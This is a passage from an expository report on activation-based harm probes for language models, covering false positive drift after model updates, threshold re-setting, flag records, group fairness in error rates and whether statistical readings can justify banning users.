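It then counts how many of the modelled scores reach the old threshold. In the sketch with the bell curves, suppose an update raises the mean of the harmless scores from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. A request that used to score 1.5 now scores 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.3 = 2.45, which is above the threshold of 2.33. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 8%. The higher mean alone would have raised it to 3.4%, and the rest of the increase comes from the wider spread, which puts more requests in the tail.

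Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second group of updates before they had any scores to test them on. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, their statistical model predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57, compared with 46 for a model that used only the mean. Many of these were easy to predict because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was right in 17 and the simpler one in nine. The full model can be used to explain a change but not to forecast it, because it requires scores from the updated language model.

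A company can get those scores by running stored benign prompts through the new model before release. Shire and Kim turned the two numbers into a check that estimates the new false positive rate from such prompts, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. In 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, the check detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of those cases. Counting how many stored prompts reached the old threshold worked about as well as Shire and Kim's check, detecting 94% and clearing 89%.

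### Re-setting the threshold

To repair the threshold, the company scores the same stored prompts with the updated model and sets the new threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. This takes one pass over the prompts and no new labels. With 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first group.

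The repair restores the false positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. In the case with the largest rise, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update, 79% at the drifted threshold, and 35% at the new threshold. The likelihood ratio of a flag returned to about 35, close to the original 39. The drifted threshold had also flagged 15% of benign prompts, so a company that looked only at detection would wrongly think the repair had made the probe worse.

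Re-setting the threshold works only if the stored prompts still resemble the harmless requests that people send. If the inputs change, the company needs a fresh sample, and somebody has to check that it is harmless. If the update has damaged the probe's ranking, no threshold will restore the old operating point. Duan repaired such probes by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, without labels. Judged by AUROC, this worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair, and the false positive rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one version and in 13 with the other. A company that uses such a map still has to measure the false positive rate and may have to re-set the threshold.

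The number of stored prompts limits how precisely a company can know its rate. Berlin gives a rule of thumb for estimating a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

With 1,000 benign prompts and a rate of 1%, only about ten prompts lie above the threshold, and the rule gives an error of about 63% of the rate in either direction. The true rate for one threshold could be from about 0.4% to 1.6%, even though the average over many repetitions is almost exactly 1%. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within a quarter of its value would take 128,000 benign prompts.

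Berlin proposes going further by translating every raw score into a false positive rate, with a new translation for each release. A translated score of 0.5 would always mean that one harmless case in 1,000 scores at least that high, and 0.7 would always mean one in 10,000. In a test on card payments, not on probes, the false positive rates on new legitimate payments were 0.1005% and 0.0093%, against targets of 0.1% and 0.01%. With translated scores, a reviewer could compare readings from different releases, but would still need each release's true positive rate, because two flags with the same false positive rate can have different likelihood ratios.

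### The record behind a flag

Suppose a company bans a user in November partly because of flags from July, and updated its model in September. The error rate it measures in November doesn't apply to the July flags. Running the July conversation through the November model doesn't settle the matter either, since that produces a new reading from different activations. To assess the old flags, the company must have recorded the following at the time:

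| What the record must hold | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, including its configuration and any system prompt or formatting around the user's text | All of these can change the activations |
| The probe version, including its weights, its layer and the rule that combines token scores | Another version can give the same conversation a different reading |
| The threshold, and the action it triggered | A threshold for a second check is weaker evidence than one for a ban |
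| The reading itself, and the score of any second classifier | A flag alone doesn't show whether the reading was borderline |
| The passage that produced the reading, and its source | The user may not have written it |
| The false positive and true positive rates for this combination, with the date, the number and kind of test cases, and whether the rates are per message or per user | Without them, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio |

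A model's name is too vague for the first row. After the change from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to version 3.1, which also added a default system prompt, Shire and Kim's probe flagged the harmless questions in XSTest about five times as often. The researchers could not separate the prompt's effect from that of the new weights. Gao's procedure stores a hash of the model, the features and the thresholds. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so a reviewer can confirm which version was in use.

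The company has to store the original reading because it may not be able to reproduce it exactly. Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers. The false positive rate hardly changed, but a single reading close to the threshold could cross it. Mishra and colleagues warn that each AUROC they measured can be reproduced on different hardware only to within about 0.02.

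Stored readings also let a company correct a mistake for everyone it affected. If it discovers that an update raised its false positive rate from 1% to 15%, it can work out the threshold that restores the 1% rate for that version and apply it to every reading since the update. This would remove about 14 in 15 of the false flags. In the Mistral example, it would also remove more than half of the correct flags, because those readings fall below the corrected threshold too.

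Such a record can contain sensitive conversations, and Gao recommends restricting access to logs and keeping as little as possible. The versions, thresholds and error rates contain no user text, so a company can keep them indefinitely. Deciding whether to keep the conversation is harder, because deleting it protects the user's privacy but also removes the best evidence that a flag was wrong.

If the company didn't measure the error rate after an update, it doesn't know how strong the flags from that period are as evidence. Even if it keeps blocking requests at the old threshold, it can leave those flags out of a user's record until it has tested the version that raised them.

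## Unequal errors between groups of users

An overall error rate can hide a high rate of false flags among specialists, and also among people who write in a particular dialect or language, or who differ from most users in gender or ethnicity. Researchers have argued for a decade about which differences in error rates between groups are unfair, mostly over tools that predict crime. One of their main results, which also applies to probes, is that a company can't equalise every kind of error at once if groups differ in how often they misuse a service.

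### Three standards and why they conflict

A probe has equal false positive rates if a harmless message is equally likely to be flagged whichever group its sender belongs to. It has equal positive predictive value if a flag is equally likely to be correct for every group. Calibration within groups applies to readings instead of flags. For example, 70% of messages with a reading of 0.7 should be harmful in each group.

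The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, but that share is one minus the positive predictive value.

Bayes' rule links the two measures. If a share p of a group's messages is harmful, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

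PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives an equation from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful messages in each of two groups, and half of its flags are right in each. In group A, 1% of messages are harmful, and in group B, 2% are. Each group has as many false flags as correct ones, so the false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.99 = 0.9% in group A and 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.98 = 1.8% in group B. A harmless message from group B is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged. If the company instead holds the false positive rate at 0.9% in both groups, 50% of flags are right in group A and 67% are right in group B.

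If a probe has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for two groups, its false positive rate for each group is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates will therefore have different false positive rates, unless the probe makes no false flags.

Calibration leads to the same conflict when one threshold applies to everyone. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) imagines using stride length to exclude anyone over six feet tall from a caving trip. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall. The rule might still wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go and 40 of the 80 men who are, because more men have long strides.

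The best-known real case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who were not rearrested. The tool's makers replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, and the published rates imply that a higher-risk label was right about 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones.

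### Refusals and bans

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) proposes choosing a fairness standard by asking what harms people and what could justify that harm. If the decision itself is the harm and only the truth about the case could justify it, people whose cases are truly alike should have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. This requires equal false positive and true positive rates across groups. Refusals fit this description well because a harmless request deserves an answer whoever sends it. The false positive rate directly measures the harm from wrong refusals, which is spread in small amounts across everyone in a group who sends harmless requests.

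A ban seriously affects one person, who can reasonably ask how strong the evidence was. Long argues that equal false positive rates are the wrong goal here. To equalise them between groups with different rates of misuse, a company has to use different thresholds, so it would ban one person and spare another who was equally likely to be a misuser. In his view, a fair procedure needs scores that are calibrated within groups and a threshold that properly weighs the harm from errors. The philosopher Brian Hedden also holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness requires. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the other criteria aren't necessary for every system but may be for some of the most widely used ones.

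For bans, a user's strongest claim is to be judged by the same standard of evidence as everyone else. Equal positive predictive value across groups is only a rough check on this, because it is an average. A value of 50% could mean that every banned user was a borderline case, or that half were certainly guilty and half certainly innocent.

Loi and colleagues' principle, however, would also require equal false positive rates for bans, since only actual misuse justifies a ban. If innocent people in one group lose their accounts twice as often as those in another, they could object even if the company applied the same standard to everyone. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) offers a way to address both concerns. She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. A difference between groups in the ratio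 of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, but does not prove it. A company could therefore require the same probability of misuse before banning anyone, and investigate the cause of any gap in wrongful bans between groups.

Two difficulties remain even if everyone accepts this. Each user belongs to many groups at once, and the philosopher Lily Hu points out that a score calibrated for one pair of groups won't be calibrated for all possible groups unless it is perfectly accurate. The second difficulty is that a company that explains a gap by different base rates has to show that the base rates differ. It can't do this by counting the probe's flags, because those depend on the probe itself. COMPAS has a similar problem, since it is meant to predict reoffending but the data record only arrests.

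### A gap without any difference in conduct

Suppose now that 1% of messages in each group are harmful, but group B's harmless messages score half a standard deviation higher on average than group A's. A threshold that flags 1% of group A's harmless messages then flags 3.4% of group B's, the same increase as when a model update shifts the bell curve of harmless scores by that amount.

If the probe catches 75% of harmful messages in both groups, a flag is right 43% of the time in group A and 18% in group B. Group B also gets more false flags, so it is worse off by both standards and the company doesn't have to choose between them. This pattern helps identify the cause. If only the base rates differ, flags can be right equally often in both groups. A shift in the scores of harmless messages makes flags less reliable for the group that gets more false flags.

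A stricter threshold reduces the number of false flags but widens the relative gap between the groups. With the same shift, a false positive rate of 0.05% in group A corresponds to 0.26% in group B, about five times as high.

Even when the false-flag rate per message is the same for everyone, heavy users receive more false flags, which can also make errors unequal between groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that groups under closer surveillance receive more false alerts. People who use a chatbot to draft everything they write in a second language could be such a group.

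### How one group's scores can come to be higher

No published study appears to report a harm probe's false positive rates separately for demographic groups of users. Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate is a single figure for all traffic. The evidence on what causes unequal errors comes from text classifiers, models' refusals and a few probe studies that compare languages.

One possible cause of unequal errors is the labels in the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the research on dialect, which dates back to two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators called significantly fewer of these tweets offensive when told the tweets' likely dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers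 trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

Using a language model to label a probe's training data avoids the prejudices of individual annotators but may introduce the model's own. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of GPT-4o's labels by hand and found that they agreed well with human labels. They also removed texts that GPT-4o found ambiguous or was unsure about from both the training and test data. If GPT-4o is less sure about unfamiliar ways of writing, this filter removes the texts on which a probe is most likely to fail. Testing the probe against labels from the same model can't reveal that model's mistakes. If the model labels harmless messages in a dialect as harmful, the test counts the probe's false flags on them as correct.

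Another cause is a lack of training data. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image requests in five dialects of English. They ran each version through three text filters, none of which is a probe on a language model. The filters flagged these shares of the harmless requests:

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI's moderation service |
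|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.09% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.25% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.17% |

The dialect with the worst results under one filter has better-than-average results under another, so developers can't infer their own probe's gaps from someone else's. OpenAI's service showed no increase in false flags, but it caught 26.9% of harmful requests in African American English, compared with 30.0% in Standard American English.

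Random typing errors that changed the requests by a similar amount hardly affected NSFW-T's false positive rate, so the filter was responding to the dialects and not just to unfamiliar text. Kim and colleagues also trained their own filters of the same kind. With only Standard American English in the training data, false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, although results varied a lot between training runs. When 1% of the training examples were in the dialects, the average gap was below 0.2 points. This suggests that adding a small amount of dialect text to the training data could fix the problem, but the same machine translation produced the dialect texts for both training and testing, and real speakers' messages are probably more varied.

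Some apparent bias comes from the choice of test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a GLM model wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Among sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false flags were on slurs that Black speakers use among themselves. The overall rate exaggerated the effect of mentioning Black people, but a user who uses these slurs in this way would still get the false flags.

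Probes provide direct evidence of differences between languages, though it concerns ranking rather than false positive rates. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, scored prompts in 23 languages along a direction derived from ten widely used languages. In languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Amharic, the scores still separated harmful from clearly harmless prompts, but harmful prompts scored lower than in widely used languages. A threshold set on English would therefore miss more harmful prompts in these languages.

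Harmless requests that sound dangerous are a harder test. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on the English prompts in XSTest and tested it on translations. On a Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.990 in Spanish, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a probe set to catch half of the harmful prompts in each language would flag 0.05% of the harmless ones in Spanish, 13% in Swahili and 41% in Amharic.

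The real contrast may be smaller. The probe was trained on the English originals of the same prompts, so its high scores in Spanish may partly reflect the model's ability to match translations to their originals. The paper also describes XSTest's unsafe prompts as safe requests, which leaves some doubt about how the researchers labelled them.

Adding languages to the training data doesn't always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained probes on several languages and tested them on prompts that mixed languages. Across four models and ten languages, AUROC rose in 19 cases and fell in 21, and never exceeded 0.557 after retraining. The labels came from another guard model, whose errors on mixed-language text would limit any probe's score.

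People who speak English as an additional language may face higher error rates even when they use English. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) reports that a British screening tool wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of healthy monolingual speakers and 28% to 37% of healthy multilingual speakers. The tool analyses speech for signs of cognitive decline, so its results are only an analogy for probe readings.

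The subjects people write about can also raise their scores, as Google's results for harmless security questions showed. The same could happen to a nurse who asks about overdoses or to someone who quotes abuse they received because of their religion. Tsatsos advises anyone who deploys a probe to measure its false positive rate on their own data. To measure the rate for these users, that data has to include their harmless questions that sound alarming.

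A stated identity can change how a model itself responds. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined 706 prompts that Google's Gemma-3-12B refused in some conditions and answered in others. Refusal rates differed significantly by the race stated in the user's profile, and they were much lower when only dialect signalled the user's identity. Selecting these prompts overstates how often the model refuses, but the study compared identities on the same prompts.

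### Gendered wording in activations

A probe can learn a group difference only if the activations contain a trace of it. In *It's How You Ask* (August 2026), Van Koevering and Field tested this for gender. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with wording that earlier research associates with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and one that was more direct and used "I". They also told the model to sign off with a name typical of men or of women.

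Linear probes on a small Llama model identified gendered writing style with 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. Wording associated with women made GPT-4's replies plainer and less formal, while the name had virtually no effect.

The probes detected a writing style, not the gender of any real person. GPT-4 had deliberately inserted the typical expressions, so the two styles were probably easier to tell apart than real men's and women's messages. Van Koevering and Field didn't report a text-only baseline, and a simple count of words like "maybe" might have done almost as well. They measured replies rather than flags, so the study doesn't show that harm probes treat men and women differently.

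A probe's training data could cause it to make more errors for some groups of users than for others. If most of the harmful examples were blunt commands and most of the harmless ones were polite, the probe could learn to treat directness as a warning sign. Users who write directly would then get more false flags, and hiding their names from the probe would not prevent this.

### Auditing without a record of users' traits

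The obvious way to audit for unequal errors is to compare flags by gender, ethnicity or first language. A company may not know these traits, and collecting them for the audit would create a sensitive database. *FairMon* (2026), which presents a fairness-monitoring tool, acknowledges that such monitoring often relies on private demographic and behavioural data.

Paired prompts avoid the problem. The auditor writes the same harmless request in two dialects or styles and compares the probe's readings, as Kim and colleagues did with their filters. This requires no information about users, but someone has to check that both versions mean the same thing. In the gendered-wording study, human raters judged that 57 of 60 prompts still asked for the same task after rewriting. Native speakers should check the dialect versions or, preferably, write them.

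Comparing readings takes far fewer messages than comparing flags. An auditor needs about 63 messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the average reading, and usually fewer if the messages are paired. But comparing averages can miss a difference among the highest readings, which are the ones that cause flags. Paired messages also share the same subject, so comparing them can't show whether one group asks more questions about a sensitive subject.

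To find gaps between groups, a company can compare how often the probe flags real traffic in different languages and on different subjects, since both can be identified from the text. For traits the text doesn't reliably reveal, it could ask volunteers to give their details to an independent body. The company would send that body each volunteer's flag count under a code number, and the body would return only the total for each group. These totals would still be estimates, because volunteers may differ from other users.

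A rate as low as 0.05% requires a large sample. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

harmless messages. The number 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If one group's rate is 0.05% and the other's is 0.1%, n is about 47,000 per group. Comparing nine groups with a tenth, and dividing the 5% risk among the nine comparisons, raises this to about 78,000. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a less demanding alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps an audit reports.

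These figures hold only if the messages are independent. If each person contributes m messages whose results have a correlation of ρ, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large. With ten messages per person and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows from 47,000 to about 89,000.

When only one message in 10,000 is harmful, almost the entire sample is harmless, so reviewers need to label only the flagged messages, which would be a few dozen per group. The reviewers should understand the dialect or subject, or they may repeat the probe's mistakes.

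Small audits can easily mislead. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compared a moderation system's errors by language. The system wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless items whose language was unknown (17%) and four of 46 in English (9%). The test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The result is therefore not evidence that the system treats the groups equally, and a company that reported "no significant difference" from such a test would tell its users very little.

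### Removing trait information from activations

A developer could try to prevent these gaps by erasing the directions in the activations that reveal dialect or gender before applying the probe, so that it can't use that information. The developer can do this on a copy of the activations, which leaves the model's replies unchanged.

One objection to erasing information from a probe's input is that the erased information may overlap with information the probe needs. When Van Koevering and Field pushed a model's activations along the direction for gendered wording, the text stayed coherent only if the push was within a narrow range. They changed the model's replies rather than a probe's input, but erasing a direction could similarly reduce a probe's accuracy.

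Detecting a trait such as dialect can sometimes help a probe avoid a mistake. The same word can be an insult from an outsider but friendly within a group, and a probe that can't detect the dialect is less likely to tell which is meant. Annotators in Sap and colleagues' study made fewer harsh judgements once they knew the dialect. Hellman makes a similar case for letting algorithms use race. For example, housing instability may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, and an algorithm that can't take race into account would have to treat it as equally strong evidence for both.

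Erasure is also likely to be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about an algorithm that doesn't know applicants' sex but favours people who studied mathematics. They argue that the algorithm still decides partly by sex, because society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. A probe without a direction for gender could likewise respond to occupations and subjects that differ between men and women. In a cascade, the second classifier also still sees the original words.

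Kim and colleagues' results suggest that retraining on more varied data addresses the cause more directly. A separate threshold for a group can correct any shift that remains. Setting one for a language is fairly easy. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language often improved a threshold, although certifying a false positive rate of 0.05% would take thousands of harmless examples. To use a separate threshold for an ethnic group, the company would have to know or guess each user's ethnicity, and if it guessed wrong, it would apply another group's threshold to that user.

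## Whether a statistical score can justify acting against an individual

Suppose a company has measured its probe's errors carefully, found no gaps between groups, and worked out that a user with a certain pattern of readings is 95% likely to be a misuser. A person who loses their account for this reason can still object that the 95% describes people who write similar messages, and that nobody has shown what this particular user did. The objection has four steps:

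1. A probe reading shows only how often people who send similar messages are misusers.
2. A company may blame a person for misuse only if it has evidence about that person's own conduct.
3. A penalty expresses blame.
4. A reading alone therefore can't justify a penalty.

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether blaming someone requires evidence of this kind, mostly by imagining trials in which the only evidence is statistical.

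### Trials with only a number as evidence

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, describes a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The chance that A did not pay is 50.1%. If a civil claim needs only to be more likely true than false, the organisers should win their case against A. They should also win against every other spectator, and could collect 1,000 admission fees even though 499 people had already paid.

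Cohen thinks the mistake is to treat proof as ordinary probability, in which any weakness in one side's case counts equally as strength in the other's. He would instead compare the strength of the case each side has made. The organisers have hardly made one against A, even though the odds slightly favour them.

The odds are much higher in a murder case invented by Charles Nesson, which Shaviro recounts in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*. Of 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 join in killing a guard and one hides in a shed. If nobody can tell who hid, each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but convicting all 25 would certainly convict an innocent man. A company would face the same problem if it banned 25 accounts because an audit showed that 24 in 25 such accounts belonged to misusers.

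In the hypothetical Blue Bus case, which Tribe (1971) discusses in *Trial by Mathematics*, a blue bus runs someone down, and the victim can show only that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. The real lawsuit behind it, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, involved no such figure. At about one in the morning, a bus forced a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car. The defendant had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus on the route at that hour, but the bus could have been a private or chartered one. Spalding (1945) wrote for the court that it was not enough for the "mathematical chances" to favour the driver somewhat. Proving a claim required "actual belief in its truth, derived from the evidence".

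A higher probability doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Thomson (1986), *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The first man is 95% likely to have caused the death. More than two-thirds of judges in a survey Thomson cites put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower, but she still expects readers to feel uneasy about convicting the first man of murder. She compares the case to a lottery with 100 tickets. We can be 95% sure that someone with five tickets will lose, but we don't know it. If more tickets were sold to other people, we could be surer, but we still wouldn't know.

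### What is missing from a bare statistic

Thomson suspects that people want evidence with the right causal connection to the alleged fact. In her version of the bus case, the victim sees that a taxi caused her accident but can't see its colour, and six in ten taxis in town that night were red. If a witness said the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why they said so, but the share of red taxis in town doesn't explain anything about this accident.

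Numerical evidence can also have the right connection to the individual case. Tribe describes a Swedish parking case in which an officer noted the positions of the air valves on two of a car's tyres and found them unchanged after the time limit. The driver said he had left and come back. The court put the chance of both valves returning to the same positions at 1 in 144, which it said left a reasonable doubt. It added that four matching valves would have been proof, because the chance would then have been 1 in 20,736. The evidence was about this particular car, although its strength depended on a calculation.

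A probe reading is more like the valves than the buses, because the text in the conversation causes it. If the user wrote that text, the reading depends on something the user did. The first step of the argument, that a reading is only a fact about similar people, is therefore wrong.

However, Thomson's account also limits what the reading is evidence of. The victim's testimony is individualised evidence that a taxi caused the accident, but not that a red taxi did, because the colour made no difference to what she saw. In the same way, a reading is individualised evidence of whatever raised it, and Wang and colleagues found that harmful phrasing can be enough to raise it. The reading is individualised evidence of a user's intent only if that intent changed what the user wrote. When a burglar and a penetration tester send the same question, the reading is not individualised evidence of either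 person's intent.

Other philosophers look for evidence that would have been different if the claim were false. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher call this property sensitivity and attribute the suspicion of statistics to a lack of it. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) point out that courts readily accept an eyewitness who identifies the bus and is right about 70% of the time, although the market share in Tribe's example gives a higher probability. If another company's bus had hit the victim, the witness would probably have said so, but the defendant would still have operated four-fifths of the blue buses.

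Applying this test to a probe means asking what reading this person would have got if they were innocent. The overall false positive rate is a poor guide because it includes conversations about recipes and homework. If someone is flagged over an attack on a company's network, the innocent explanation is probably that they were discussing an authorised test, which they would have described in much the same words. A reading can therefore be sensitive to whether someone is discussing an attack but barely sensitive to whether they have permission for it.

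In a third account, the philosopher Martin Smith asks whether an error would need a special explanation. If an eyewitness is wrong, we expect to find a reason, such as bad light or a lie. No such reason is needed if the bus turns out to belong to a smaller company, because one in five blue buses does.

Probe readings vary in how well they meet this test. If a probe gave a cake recipe a reading of 0.99, an engineer would look for a fault. Developers expect some false flags on questions about exploiting software, so one of these would not prompt a search. A false flag needs even less explanation when a company deliberately uses a wide safety margin, as Anthropic does on Fable 5. A flag in these circumstances can justify caution, but on Smith's account it is a very poor basis for blame.

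Even a sensitive reading doesn't fully solve the rodeo problem, because the probability that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate, and therefore on other people's behavior. If a company banned anyone whose probability of misuse was above 85%, two people who sent the same messages could be treated differently because others in their groups misused the service at different rates. The company could count a low base rate in a user's favor without letting a high one make up for a weak reading, but it would then miss more misusers in the groups where misuse is common.

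### The cost of ignoring accurate scores

The usual reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. An eyewitness can be mistaken, and Thomson accepts that some statistics are more reliable than some eyewitnesses. Shaviro points out that a verdict for the victim in the Blue Bus case appears to minimise the risk of error. In 100 such accidents, always ruling for the victim would be wrong 20 times, and always ruling for the company 80 times.

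Refusing to use an accurate score also harms people. If a company's scruples keep it from acting on a probe that correctly identifies a ransomware gang, the gang's targets suffer. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper in the same debate, uses the phrase "knowledge-fetishism" for a related worry. It would be odd to choose a procedure merely because its verdicts counted as knowledge if another punished fewer innocent people and let fewer guilty ones go.

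This reply shows that a statistic can sometimes be enough, but not that an AI company may act on one without looking for other evidence. Tribe argues that when a plaintiff offers only a statistic and can't explain the lack of other evidence, that lack should count against the plaintiff. If the statistic were enough, plaintiffs would have no reason to look for anything better. The company with four-fifths of the blue buses would also have to pay for every unexplained blue bus accident, however carefully its drivers drove. Tribe allows that a statistic might be enough if the plaintiff had a good reason for having no other evidence.

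An AI company rarely has such a reason, because it usually holds the conversation and the account's history and can ask the user for an explanation. Reading millions of conversations is expensive and intrusive, so the company has good reason to use probes to choose which ones to read. It has less reason to skip the reading before closing someone's account, since far fewer conversations are involved. It has a better excuse if it deleted the text to protect users' privacy, or if it has to stop an attack within minutes. In the second case, it can suspend the account first and read the conversation afterwards.

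When a company looks further, it has to count the evidence that doesn't fit its suspicion as well as the evidence that does. Tribe describes a murder trial in which an expert compared 40 particles from the victim's clothing with particles from the defendant's car and clothes, and found that 27 matched. The expert put the chance of a coincidental match at one in ten for each particle, and the chance of 27 such matches at one in 10 to the 27th power. Because he ignored the 13 particles that did not match, his figure was billions of times smaller than his own assumptions implied. A company would make the same mistake if it searched a year of someone's conversations and showed a reviewer only the five highest readings.

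### Refusals, bans and police reports

Even if blame needs individualised evidence, many burdens don't express blame. Airport staff search bags without accusing their owners of anything. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from other unpleasant treatment because it expresses condemnation.

Refusing a single request is usually a precaution rather than a penalty. The company only needs to believe that answering this text would be too risky, and it can refuse everyone who sends it. The probe reading is evidence about that risk. So the argument against penalties doesn't apply, and the company can justify the refusal by weighing the probability of harm against what the user loses by not getting an answer.

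A precaution can still be unfair. It should be no more burdensome than the risk requires, and it should end when the risk does. A biologist who gets refusals every day for months may lose as much as someone with a short ban, although no single refusal is an accusation. If the company later counts those refusals as violations, it turns a precaution into a penalty without new evidence.

A ban can be a precaution, such as a suspension while someone checks the conversation, or an accusation, such as a permanent ban with a message that the user broke the rules. An accusation needs evidence that the user did so. Companies can also describe a permanent ban as risk management, since it prevents future misuse. One test of this description is whether the company would restore the account if it learned that the user was harmless, since a company that only wanted to reduce risk would have no reason to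 refuse.

A police report is harder to classify, because the police decide what happens next. On Thomson's account, someone who says "I know" invites the listener to rely on what they say. The more the listener would lose by relying on a false claim, compared with ignoring a true one, the surer the speaker has to be of having something that guarantees the claim. A speaker with weaker grounds can say that the claim is highly probable. Much of the loss from a mistaken police report falls on the user instead of the police, which is a further reason for care.

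A company that tells the police "this user is planning an attack" because of a high probe reading is claiming more than it knows. It could instead send the relevant text and say that a classifier flagged it, how often such flags are wrong, and whether a person has read the conversation. If lives may be at risk, even weak evidence can be worth sending, as long as the police can see how weak it is.

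### How American courts treat similar evidence

American courts have rules for deciding when a technical method is reliable enough to use as evidence. These rules don't bind companies, so Anthropic or Google can block a request or close an account without meeting them. They would apply directly if a prosecutor, or a company defending itself against a lawsuit, wanted to use a probe reading in court.

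In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that a federal judge may consider before letting an expert testify about a scientific method. None is decisive alone. A probe would do well on some and badly on others:

| Daubert factor | How it applies to a probe |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, but mostly against labels on texts, not against established facts about users |
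| Have other scientists been able to review it? | Researchers have published many probe designs, but outsiders can't inspect a company's deployed probe |
| What is its error rate? | A company can measure it for one probe, model and threshold, but the rate per user is usually unknown |
| Do standards control its use? | A company can fix its thresholds and keep records, but Anthropic has not published its standards for using probes in enforcement |
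| Do experts generally accept it? | Many accept probes for screening, but McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on theirs alone |

The answers depend on what the reading is supposed to prove. Published tests could help an expert argue that a text resembles requests for cyberattacks, but they would give much less support to testimony that the writer intended an attack.

Polygraphs raise the same difficulty because what they measure has more than one cause. They record signs such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating, which can change when a person lies but also when an honest person fears not being believed.

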